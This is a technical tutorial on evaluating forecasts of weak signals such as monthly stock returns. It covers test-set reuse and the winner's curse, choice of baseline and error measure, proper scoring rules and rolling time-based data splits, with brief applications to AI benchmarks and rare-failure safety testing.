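# Evaluating predictions of weak signals when the test set is reused

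## Weak signals, held-out tests and the effect of testing many times

For some quantities, even a very good forecast is only slightly better than guessing the average. Next month's stock return is the standard example, and whether a language model will misbehave in a given conversation is a newer one. Such quantities have a *weak signal*, meaning that the predictable part of the outcome is small compared with the unpredictable part. Researchers who think they can predict such a quantity test their model on data they did not use to build it. This works well if they test once, but they usually test many models and report the best result. When the signal is weak, the best of many useless models can easily outscore a model with some predictive power.

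### Signal, noise and R²

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, split a stock return, net of the interest on a safe asset, into three terms:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the part that an investor could know one period ahead, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is a random shock. Both $x_t$ and the shock average zero. The *population R²* is the predictable share of the variance:

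$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The population R² is a property of the process that generates the returns. An R² computed from a finite sample only estimates it, often badly. The population R² also determines the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sigma_x^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which equals $R^2/(1-R^2)$ and is close to R² when R² is small.

Noise in this sense depends on what the forecaster measures. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives an example from experiments on gambling. If people value the same lottery differently depending on how the experimenter presents it, then no model whose only inputs are the prizes and the odds can predict their answers perfectly. Adding the presentation as an input might improve the predictions.

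Forecasts of monthly stock returns have a very small out-of-sample R², meaning R² measured on data not used to fit the model. Campbell and Thompson forecast the S&P 500 index from the ratio of ten years' average company earnings to the current share price, and got an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. When they tied their forecasts more closely to a theory of share prices, the figures ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) likewise puts the figure for stock returns generally below 1%, compared with an average above 30% for the electricity-market returns it forecasts.

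An R² of 0.5% is therefore a reasonable example of a real but weak monthly signal. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a month, the predictable part has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Campbell and Thompson calculate that an investor who weighs average return against variance could use the forecast with an R² of 0.43% to raise a portfolio's average monthly excess return by about 36%. They also argue that a regression with a large R² would be too profitable to believe, so investors should suspect that it is spurious.

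### Training, validation and test sets

A flexible model can *overfit*, which means it fits the noise in its training data and then does badly on new data. When the signal is weak, even a slightly flexible model can overfit. A regression of 600 months of pure noise on 30 irrelevant variables will appear, on average, to explain 30/599 of the variance, or about 5%, which is ten times what a real predictor with an R² of 0.5% explains.

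The usual defence is to divide the data into three parts. Researchers fit each model on the *training set*, then use a separate *validation set* to choose between the fitted models, for example to decide how many layers a neural network should have. They keep the *test set* for the end, to report how well the chosen model performs.

Why should anyone trust the final number? Suppose a researcher has settled on a model $f$ before opening the test set. Each test case is a fresh draw from the same source as future cases, so the expected error of $f$ on a test case equals its expected error on a future one. The same then holds for the average over the whole test set:

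$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error of } f] = \text{true error of } f$$

The score is *unbiased* because the model was fixed before the test set was opened. On any one test set it will be somewhat too high or too low, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but it has no tendency to be too high. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, states that the score is an accurate estimate only when the model is independent of the held-out data. Whether the future resembles the test period is a separate concern, and a serious one for stock returns.

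The validation set does not meet that condition for the selected model, because the researcher chose that model for its validation score. The test set therefore has to be separate from the validation set.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a social-science contest that followed this design. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes from data gathered six years earlier. The organisers used one portion of the data for a public leaderboard during the five-month contest and another to pick the winner. After thousands of submissions, the winning model did hardly better than a simple baseline and its predictions were close to the average outcome, which is a disappointing but typical result for an honest test of a weak signal.

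### Twenty useless predictors

Now let the evaluator open the test set more than once. Take 600 months of test data, which is fifty years, and judge each predictor by its *t-statistic*: the estimated slope between forecast and outcome, divided by the standard error of that slope. For a real predictor with an R² of 0.5%, the t-statistic averages about

$$\sqrt{600 \times \frac{0.005}{0.995}} \approx 1.7$$

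and luck moves it up or down with a standard deviation of about 1. For a useless predictor the average is zero and the luck is the same size.

Suppose the evaluator tries 20 useless, unrelated predictors. Their t-statistics behave like 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. According to a University of Washington table, the largest of 20 such draws averages 1.87, which is above the real predictor's 1.7. For 100 draws, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an average difference of 5.015 between the largest and the smallest. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the largest averages half of that, about 2.5.

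| What the evaluator reports | Average t-statistic over 600 months | R² implied by that t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One real predictor, true R² 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| Best of 20 useless predictors | 1.9 | 0.6% |
| Best of 100 useless predictors | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| One real predictor, true R² 30% | 16 | 30% |

The real predictor ranks first slightly less than half the time when compared with the 20 useless ones, and about a quarter of the time when compared with 100. A conventional significance threshold does not reliably identify it either. The real predictor's t-statistic exceeds 1.96 about 41% of the time, and at least one of the 20 useless predictors exceeds that threshold about 40% of the time.

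Each of the 20 scores was an unbiased estimate of its predictor's quality, which was zero. The error arose when the evaluator picked the highest score, because doing so selects for luck as well as quality. The amount by which the best of several scores overstates its model's true quality is called the *selection bias*, or the winner's curse.

The last row of the table shows why people who work with strong signals can often ignore the effect of testing many times. At an R² of 30%, the expected t-statistic is 16, while the best of a million useless predictors would average less than 5. Luck is as large as before in absolute terms, but small compared with the true difference.

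More data would also help in the weak case, but no more is available. The evaluator would need roughly 3,200 months of returns, or 265 years, to raise the real predictor's expected t-statistic to 4.

The example is harsher than most real cases in one way and milder in another. It is harsher because 20 variants of one idea succeed and fail together, so they are less likely to produce a lucky success than 20 unrelated predictors. It is milder because the evaluator knows that there were 20 tries. A reader of a published result often doesn't know the number of tries, and the formal corrections for many tries all require some account of what the researchers tried.

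### Three kinds of reuse

The 20 predictors are a case of *independent reuse*, because the evaluator could have listed them all in advance and no result influenced what came next. The bias also doesn't depend on training anything. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about researchers who write several prompts for a language model, score each against the same human-labelled texts and keep the best. The winning prompt's score is still too optimistic, even though the model never changes.

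In *adaptive reuse*, earlier test results influence which model the researcher tries next. A team submits a model, sees the score, adjusts the model and submits again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be one in the strictest sense once information from it has reached the modeller. The book advises keeping several test sets and using each as a validation set after its round of evaluation. With adaptive reuse, the number of models submitted no longer measures the opportunity for a lucky score, because the modeller has used the test set to choose among a much larger set of models. Someone who deliberately exploits the feedback can inflate a score far faster than by trying models blindly.

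The bias from reusing a test set depends heavily on the number of items in it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports experiments with automated loops that repeatedly generate changes to a system and accept or reject them by their scores on a reused set of items. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the reused items overstated the gain on held-out items by an average of 10.8 points for the smallest set and 1.8 points for the largest. A separate audit on 32 items that the loop had never used for selection showed almost no bias, but with so few items its typical error was 8 or 9 points. For the largest set, the biased estimate from the reused items was closer to the truth overall than the audit's estimate.

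*Leakage* is a separate problem, in which test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data. It makes even the first test result misleading, and counting the tries does not help. The problem has grown with language models, which developers train on huge collections of web text. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for locking them away. An evaluator often cannot tell what a given model was trained on. The essay compares a model that has seen test material in training to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

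The three problems are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. For instance, a private test set that nobody can train on addresses leakage, but if researchers test 100 models on it, the highest score will still be partly due to luck.

### The same problem in AI evaluation

Many comparisons between AI systems involve strong signals. If one model solves 30% of a set of problems and another solves 80%, the arithmetic above is unnecessary. It matters when the models' scores are close, as they usually are near the top of a leaderboard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The choice of questions alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

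Developers also report results on the same public question sets, known as *benchmarks*, for months or years. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 software-engineering tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 173 models on it. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the paper estimates that selection alone had inflated that figure by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. The estimate covers only the luck involved in ranking models by score, so any adaptive tuning or leakage would add to the inflation.

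Developers also now often tune prompts by letting a program search for the one that gets the best score out of a model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that finding which prompt did best on the questions used in the search is different from finding how well the prompt that such a search returns will do on new questions. The winning prompt's score shows only that it did best on the search questions.

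Safety evaluations can also miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Asking each question only once makes such failures easier to miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling drew at least one harmful answer to significantly more of the questions, including from models that had looked safe.

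Predictions of rare events also have a low R², even when they are useful. For example, a model might misbehave in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and a warning system might flag 5% of conversations, 1 in 100 of which contain misbehaviour. The system would catch half of all the misbehaviour, but its R² would be 0.43%, the same as for Campbell and Thompson's stock forecast.

Selection distorts measured rates of rare events, just as it distorts measured returns. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 conversations each, and every version misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations on average. About seven versions will show no misbehavior in testing. The developer might release one of these and cite its clean record, but its true rate of misbehavior would still be 1 in 1,000.

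## Choosing a baseline and an error measure

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to decide how to measure its errors and which simple forecast it must beat. Most sensible choices lead to the same verdict when the signal is strong, but when it is weak, the same forecasts can fail under one measure or baseline and succeed under another.

### What each measure rewards

In this table, $y_t$ is the outcome of test case $t$ and $f_t$ is the forecast of it.

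| Measure | Definition | Forecast that scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Average of $(y_t-f_t)^2$ | The mean of the possible outcomes |
| Mean absolute error | Average of $\lvert y_t-f_t\rvert$ | Their median |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | Mean absolute error, divided by the average absolute change between successive training observations | Their median |
| Mean absolute percentage error | Average of $\lvert y_t-f_t\rvert / \lvert y_t\rvert$ | For positive outcomes, a value below the median |
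| Correlation | Covariance of $f_t$ and $y_t$, divided by the product of their standard deviations | Any forecast that moves with the predictable part, at any level or scale |
| Out-of-sample R² | One minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the baseline's | The mean of the possible outcomes |

People often report the square root of the mean squared error, or RMSE, because it is in the same units as the outcome.

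The last column matters because a forecaster who is unsure of the outcome still has to give one number. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that the best number depends on the error measure, and that the best numbers differ most when most outcomes are zero. Suppose a shop sells no units of a spare part in six weeks out of ten and five units in each of the other four. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. A forecast of 2 minimises the average squared error, but a forecast of 0 minimises the average absolute error, and a manager who followed the second forecast would never stock the part. Percentage error is undefined in the weeks without sales because it would require dividing by zero.

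Rare misbehaviour by a language model follows the same pattern. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, predicting that it never happens gives the lowest absolute error.

Correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the average level and scale of the forecasts. A forecaster who is 20 points too high every month, or who exaggerates every movement tenfold, would get the same correlation without that error.

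Out-of-sample R² builds the comparison with a baseline forecast $b_t$ into the measure:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - f_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - b_t)^2}$$

Campbell and Thompson set $b_t$ to the average of all returns up to the month before.

### How small a real gain looks

Suppose that monthly stock returns have a standard deviation, or *volatility*, of 4.5%, and that a forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, with an R² of 0.5%. Always forecasting the long-run average gives an RMSE of 4.50%. The forecaster's RMSE is

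$$4.5\% \times \sqrt{1 - 0.005} \approx 4.49\%$$

A results table rounded to one decimal place would show no difference. The correlation between forecast and outcome is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07. If returns follow a bell curve, the forecast puts a month on the correct side of the average about 52% of the time. A forecaster who had to estimate the predictable part from past data would do worse.

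### Zero, the past average or the last value

Suppose a forecaster with no skill always predicts the true long-run average return, which is 0.5% a month after subtracting interest. Volatility is again 4.5%, and each month's return is independent of the others. The forecaster's R² is zero against a baseline of the average. Against a baseline of zero return, it is about 1.2%, more than twice the R² of the real signal above. Against a baseline that repeats last month's return, it is 50%, because the difference between two independent returns has twice the variance of a single return.

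MASE can mislead in the same way. Its divisor is the average error of a simple forecast that repeats the last value, so a MASE below 1 means only that a forecast's average error is smaller than that. Always forecasting the average gives a MASE of about 0.71 when returns are independent and normally distributed.

A past average is only an estimate, and an average over a few months can predict worse than a forecast of zero. An average of $n$ months adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, where $\sigma$ is the volatility, while a forecast of zero adds the square of the true average. With the figures above, the past average becomes the better baseline after about 81 months. For a single stock with an average excess return of 0.6% a month and a volatility of 12%, this takes 400 months, or 33 years. Many stocks have shorter histories than that, so comparing a model with their past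 averages can make the model look better than it is.

Campbell and Thompson made their baseline as strong as possible by using returns back to 1871, even when testing predictors with much shorter histories. They concede that this favours the baseline, but argue that an investor would have had the same advantage. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) instead uses zero as its main baseline, to avoid the noise in an estimated average, and repeats the tests against the past average. R² was generally lower against the past average, but the comparison between methods changed little. Publishing both sets of figures is good practice because readers can see how much the R² depends on the baseline.

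A complicated model can also use the past average without this being obvious. In 2024 Kelly and co-authors reported that regressions with very large numbers of inputs could time the stock market. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ability to the model's correlation with the past average return. The model had no constant term, but its inputs did not average zero, so a weighted sum of them could act as a constant. When Guo and colleagues shifted the inputs to average zero, the model lost its forecasting power.

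### An audit of S&P 500 forecasts

For share prices, as opposed to returns, the simple forecast to beat is *persistence*, which predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) audited how researchers test neural networks on the S&P 500 index and identified three practices that make the networks look more accurate than they are.

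Some researchers smooth the test prices before scoring the forecasts. Smoothing removes much of the unpredictable movement, so a model gets credit for matching prices at which nobody could have traded. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points. Other researchers report the best of many training runs that differ only in their random starting values, which the paper estimates has an effect of 1 to 3 points. A third practice is to leave out the persistence baseline, so readers can't see that the model's error is unimpressive, though the error itself is unchanged. According to the paper, the three practices together can turn an RMSE of about 55 points into a reported 34. The paper doesn't tabulate an experiment behind that figure, so it is best read as an illustration.

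Their own test is much better documented. They used daily data from January 2006 to July 2025 and kept roughly the last 966 trading days for testing. The inputs were the latest closing price and eight other variables, including interest rates, unemployment and indicators of recent price trends. They fitted five kinds of linear regression and 24 designs of recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Half were plain recurrent networks (RNNs) and half were LSTMs, which add a mechanism for retaining information. They trained each network design 30 times and scored every forecast against actual prices.

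| Forecast of the next day's close | RMSE, index points | R² against persistence, from the RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0% |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | −5.6% |
| Best LSTM, average of 30 runs | 54.06 | −3.4% |
| Best RNN, average of 30 runs | 53.97 | −3.1% |
| Luckiest of 180 single-layer RNN runs | 52.99 | +0.6% |

No regression beat persistence, and no network design did so on average. If Sitaula and Opitz had reported only their best run, they would have reported an R² of 0.6% (last row). A real weak signal would have an R² of that size, but this one came from the luckiest of 180 runs.

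Correlation would have hidden the failure. The best RNN's forecasts had a correlation of 0.9972 with the actual prices, but persistence scored 0.9973. The network's R² would be about 99% if the baseline were the index's average level over the test period, but it is −3% when the baseline is the previous day's close.

The audit covers one index, one set of inputs and one test period of under four years, so it can't rule out a small predictable part in daily returns. Forecasting the price level also makes the task harder than necessary, because the network must learn to copy today's price almost perfectly before it can improve on persistence. A network that forecasts the change in price can match persistence by predicting zero. Sitaula and Opitz suggest returns as a more learnable target.

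### Useful forecasts with a negative R²

A negative out-of-sample R² means that the model had a larger squared error than the baseline. The forecasts may still contain information. Suppose a forecaster identifies the predictable part of returns perfectly but multiplies it by $c$. The out-of-sample R² is then

$$R^2_{OS} = R^2\,(2c - c^2)$$

When the true R² is 0.5%, a forecaster who predicts deviations from the average that are three times too large scores −1.5%. The exaggeration doesn't change how the forecasts rank the months, and dividing the predicted deviations by three would restore the 0.5%. The evaluator has to find that divisor on the validation set, not the test set.

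Estimation error also lowers the score. A regression that estimates one slope from $T$ months of data adds roughly $1/T$ of the return variance to its squared error. With 20 years of data, that is about 0.4%, so a real predictor with an R² of 0.5% has an expected out-of-sample R² of only 0.1%. With ten years, the expected figure is −0.3%. A useless predictor also has a negative expected out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson, crediting Clark and West, note that a result of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence *for* predictability.

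For example, they forecast monthly returns from the ratios of dividends, earnings and company assets to share prices. When they estimated the relationship by unconstrained regression, the out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. Their theory-based forecasts from the same ratios all scored above zero. The ratios contained useful information, but the estimated slopes were too noisy to reveal it.

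If forecasts have a negative R², a claim that they are still useful needs to be tested with its own measure, chosen in advance. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) argues that knowing whether returns will be positive or negative matters more to investors than a low statistical error. It tests forecasts with a trading rule that holds shares when the predicted excess return is positive and a safe asset otherwise, and deducts 0.1% of the portfolio for each switch between them.

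A rule that holds shares unless the forecast excess return is negative suits large predicted swings better than weak monthly signals. With an average monthly excess return of 0.5% and an R² of 0.5%, the ideal forecast would be negative in only about 6% of months. In the other 94%, the rule would hold shares however much the forecast varied.

### What a small R² is worth to an investor

An investor who varies the size of the holding can use more of the forecast. How much this helps depends on how good the investment was to begin with, as measured by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, is about 1.2%.

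Their investor likes a high average return and dislikes variance, with a strength of dislike $\gamma$. Without a forecast, the best policy is a constant holding, which earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$. An investor who knows the predictable part $x_t$ holds $(\mu + x_t)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ of the portfolio in shares, where $\mu$ is the average excess return and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part. This means holding more when the forecast is high and less when it is low, and it earns on average

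$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

The proportional gain from having the forecast is therefore

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2}$$

The investor's dislike of variance cancels out, so the proportional gain depends on the size of R² relative to $S^2$. With an R² of 0.5% and an $S^2$ of 1.2%, the forecast that lowered the RMSE from 4.50% to 4.49% would raise the average excess return by about 42%.

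The 42% overstates the benefit because part of it is a reward for taking more risk. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) uses the same model to compare Sharpe ratios, which account for the extra risk. By this measure, the forecast raises the Sharpe ratio by about 19%. That is still a good improvement for an R² of 0.5%, but the calculation assumes that the investor knows $x_t$ exactly and pays no trading costs.

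Campbell and Thompson also ran a more realistic calculation for an investor who can't bet against shares and can borrow only up to half the portfolio's value. After allowing for risk but before trading costs, the gains were commonly half a percentage point a year. A lower R² did not always mean a smaller gain. For monthly forecasts, some predictors had a lower R² in 1980–2005 than in the preceding quarter-century but were worth more to the investor.

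The formula is a useful check on results that look too good. The best method in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* had an average monthly R² of 4.1% across 17 industry portfolios, measured against the past average. If those portfolios had the same Sharpe ratio as the whole market, the formula implies that an investor could have more than quadrupled the average excess return. A gain that large is a good reason to check the result closely, though it doesn't prove there was a mistake.

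Replacing R² with the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that trades on the forecasts doesn't avoid the problem of weak evidence. According to *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026), error in estimating the signal can invalidate the usual confidence calculations for a Sharpe ratio. The paper develops a correction and finds significant gains mainly in portfolios that buy some stocks and bet against others. No strategy for timing the whole market significantly beat any benchmark, with or without the correction.

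### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 2% risk that a language model will misbehave in a conversation. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the forecast probability. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error, the average of $(y-q)^2$. The *log score* is the average of $-\log q$ when the event happens and $-\log(1-q)$ when it doesn't. Lower scores are better under these definitions, as in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), but some authors reverse the sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that, among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

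Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes, because if the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(y-q)^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest at $q = p$. The log score is also strictly proper, but absolute error is not. For an event with a true risk of 2%, an honest forecast of 2% has an expected absolute error of 0.039, while a forecast of zero has 0.020, so an evaluator using absolute error would reward people for denying that the risk exists.

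The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gave it 1 in a million. The Brier score penalises them almost equally, at 0.998 and 1.000. The log score, using natural logarithms, gives penalties of 6.9 and 13.8, and an infinite penalty to anyone who called the event impossible. The log score is the better choice when false certainty is the main danger, but a single case can dominate its average.

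Even perfect knowledge of a rare risk barely improves the Brier score. Suppose that half of all conversations have a 3% risk of misbehaviour and half have a 1% risk. A forecaster who can't tell them apart says 2% every time and has an expected Brier score of $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. One who knows each risk exactly scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.03 \times 0.97) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 \times 0.99) = 0.0195$$

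The improvement is 0.5%, the same as the R² of the stock-return signal. But knowing which half of the conversations is riskier is still valuable, because a team with time to review only half could catch 75% of the misbehaviour instead of 50%.

The log score improves by 2.7% in this example, which looks more impressive, but it is also noisier. Under either score, the evaluator would need about 3,000 conversations for the expected improvement to reach twice its standard error.

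The *Brier skill score* is the percentage improvement in the Brier score over a baseline. Petropoulos and colleagues class it as improper, although the Brier score is proper, because it divides by the baseline's score, which also depends on the outcomes. On a single case with a 2% baseline, someone who believed the risk was 3% would maximise their expected skill score by reporting almost zero. In a large test set, no single outcome changes the divisor much, so the distortion is slight.

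### Fixing the measure in advance

Petropoulos and colleagues warn that researchers can choose accuracy measures, rival methods or test data that exaggerate the benefits of a new method. Five measures and three baselines allow 15 comparisons, and reporting the most favorable one creates selection bias, just as reporting the best of several models does. The evaluator should write down and date the following choices before anyone scores a model on the test set.

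1. Decide what the forecast is for, and choose a measure that rewards it. Someone who needs an average should not use absolute error, and someone who needs a probability should use a proper score.
2. Try several simple baselines on the training and validation data and commit to the most accurate. Specify how much history it may use.
3. Name one measure that will decide the result. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a diverse set of measures in their advice on comparing methods, but elsewhere in the review they say that it usually makes no sense to judge one point forecast by several. A reasonable compromise is to publish the others as description only.
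4. Score the forecasts against outcomes as they occurred, without smoothing.
5. If training involves chance, fix the number of runs and report their average and spread, as Sitaula and Opitz recommend.
6. For any claim about profit, state the trading rule, its costs and how the calculation allows for risk.
7. Work out how large a believable gain would look in the chosen measure, and report enough decimal places to show it. If a real signal would lower the RMSE from 4.50% to 4.49%, then a model that lowers it to 4.20% has an R² of 13%, and the evaluator should start looking for an error.

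## Splitting the data in time

After choosing the baseline and the error measure, the evaluator decides which data each model may learn from. The standard method is to go through the months in order and make each forecast using only the data available at the time. If the evaluator drew test months at random, a model could forecast 2010 after learning from 2015 data, which no real forecaster would have had.

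### The rolling procedure

The *forecast origin* is the date on which the forecaster makes a forecast, and the forecast may not use any later information.

1. Set the forecast origin, for example 31 December 2009, and remove everything that was not yet public.
2. Fit each candidate model on the earlier part of the remaining data, for example 1970 to 2004.
3. Use the later part, 2005 to 2009, as a validation set to choose between the candidates.
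4. Refit the chosen model on data up to the origin.
5. Forecast the return for January 2010, and work out the baseline forecast from the same data.
6. Compare both forecasts with the actual return and record the errors.
7. Move the origin forward by a month and repeat from step 1 until the data run out.
8. Calculate the chosen measure from all the recorded errors.

Because the model changes during the evaluation, the final score measures the whole routine of fitting, tuning and refitting. A team that plans to use one fitted model for years without updating it should test that model instead.

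Refitting at every step can take a lot of computation, and how much it helps depends on the data. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on the sales of tens of thousands of retail products with stable demand. With one exception, the models' errors rose by less than 5% even if they were never refitted during a year-long test.

*HARd to Beat* (Audrino and Chassot, 2024) found the opposite for the daily volatility of 1,445 US stocks. Audrino and Chassot used a simple linear model that predicts tomorrow's volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Refitting it every two or five days, instead of daily, made it much less accurate. With daily refitting and a long enough window, no machine-learning model with the same inputs beat it. They argue that differences in fitting explain why some earlier studies favoured machine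 learning. A baseline's window and refitting schedule therefore need as much care as those of the model it is compared with.

### Fixed, rolling and expanding windows

Suppose the data start in 1970 and the test starts in 2010. The three usual schemes differ in what the model learns from.

| Scheme | Training data for January 2010 | Training data for January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Single fixed split | 1970–2009 | 1970–2009 |
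| Rolling window of 20 years | 1990–2009 | 2000–2019 |
| Expanding window | 1970–2009 | 1970–2019 |

A fixed split takes little compute, but every forecast depends on one set of estimates, so an unlucky estimate can distort all the results. An expanding window has the least estimation noise. A rolling window drops old data that may no longer be relevant.

With a weak signal, noise is usually the larger problem. Estimating a slope from $k$ months of data adds about $1/k$ of the return variance to the squared error, so a real predictor with an R² of 0.5% needs about 200 months of training data before its expected out-of-sample R² rises above zero.

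A long window has its own cost if the relationship changes. Scale the predictor and the return so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose the slope drifts at random, with its monthly changes having variance $q$. An estimate from the last $k$ months then lags behind the current slope, and the two sources of error add up to roughly

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{qk}{3}$$

This is smallest when $k = \sqrt{3/q}$. If the slope typically moves by half its present size over 20 years, the best window is about 63 years and the expected R² is 0.24%. If it typically moves by its full present size over that time, the best window is about 32 years and the expected R² is slightly below zero. Gradual change is therefore a poor reason to use a short window when the signal is this weak. If the slope changes any faster, the signal is still real, but a regression of this kind can't use it to predict.

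Short windows make more sense when the signal is stronger, observations are more frequent or change is abrupt. Audrino and Chassot found that the best window for daily volatility, which is much easier to predict than returns, was roughly two and a half to four years. Some of the market-timing regressions by Kelly and co-authors used only 12 months of data, which led to a dispute about what the regressions had learned.

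### Choosing the model and the window together

The best window also depends on the model. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* proves an upper bound on how far a fitted model's squared error exceeds the lowest possible error in month $t$. Leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}_t(f)}_{\text{wrong type of model}} + \underbrace{r_k(\mathcal{F})+\frac{1}{n_k}}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{\max_{t-k\le\tau\le t-1}\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)}_{\text{outdated data}}$$

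Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a type of model, such as linear regression, and $\mathcal{E}_t(f)$ is the excess error of a model $f$ of that type. The window covers $k$ months and contains $n_k$ training cases. The term $r_k(\mathcal{F})$ measures how easily this type of model fits noise; for a linear regression with $d$ inputs, it is at most proportional to $d/n_k$. The last term is the largest difference between any event's probability in a past month and its probability in the current month.

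A more flexible model reduces the first term but increases the second. A longer window reduces the second but may increase the third. Flexible models therefore need longer windows, which expose them more to outdated data. In the three US recessions between 1990 and 2009, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all available history in more than half of 17 industries.

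Nobody can calculate the last term in advance, so the paper proposes a tournament that chooses a model and training window each month from past data. The tournament randomly assigns 80% of the trading days in every past month to training and 20% to validation. It then fits random forests and three kinds of linear regression, with various settings, on windows ranging from one month to all available history.

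1. Pick one remaining candidate at random.
2. Compare it with each of the others through the difference in their squared errors on the validation days.
3. For each pair, choose how far back to look. A longer look-back averages out more noise, but the method penalises it if its result differs from that of a shorter one by more than noise can explain.
4. Keep the candidates that beat the one picked in step 1 and repeat. If none did, that candidate wins.

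Using daily returns from 1990 to 2016, the paper compared the tournament with simpler ways of choosing between models. The table shows the average R² of the monthly results, measured against a forecast of zero.

| How the method chose a model | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Latest 32 months of validation data | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
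| Latest 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All validation data | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

A different fixed look-back did best in each recession, so an investor could not have known in advance which one to use. Over the full period, the tournament raised R² by a modest 0.6 points, or 14% in relative terms, compared with using all the validation data. The December 2025 version of the paper had reported an improvement of 14–23%. The recession results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test includes only five months of the 1990 recession and six of the 2001 recession.

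The R² values are also high for stock returns, possibly because some predictors contain future information. The paper assigns some monthly figures, including portfolio returns, to every trading day in the same month. Without a lag, a forecast for 3 March could use returns from the rest of March. The paper mentions lagging only when it describes a different group of factors. Such a leak would affect all the methods in the table, so it would cast more doubt on the R² values than on the ranking of the methods.

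### Gaps and cross-validation

Some forecasts cover a long period, so the outcomes of neighbouring cases overlap. Suppose a forecaster on 31 December 2019 wants to predict the stock return for 2020. The outcome of a training case dated 30 November 2019 is the return from December 2019 to November 2020, which shares 11 of its 12 months with the target. If monthly returns are independent and equally variable, a model that copied this outcome would have an R² of 83% without any skill.

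The latest case the forecaster could have used is dated 31 December 2018, because its outcome was complete by the end of 2019. The evaluator should therefore leave out the 11 cases dated January to November 2019. In general, if outcomes last $h$ months, they should leave out the last $h-1$ monthly cases. If the outcome is an economic statistic published weeks later, the evaluator must leave out more cases.

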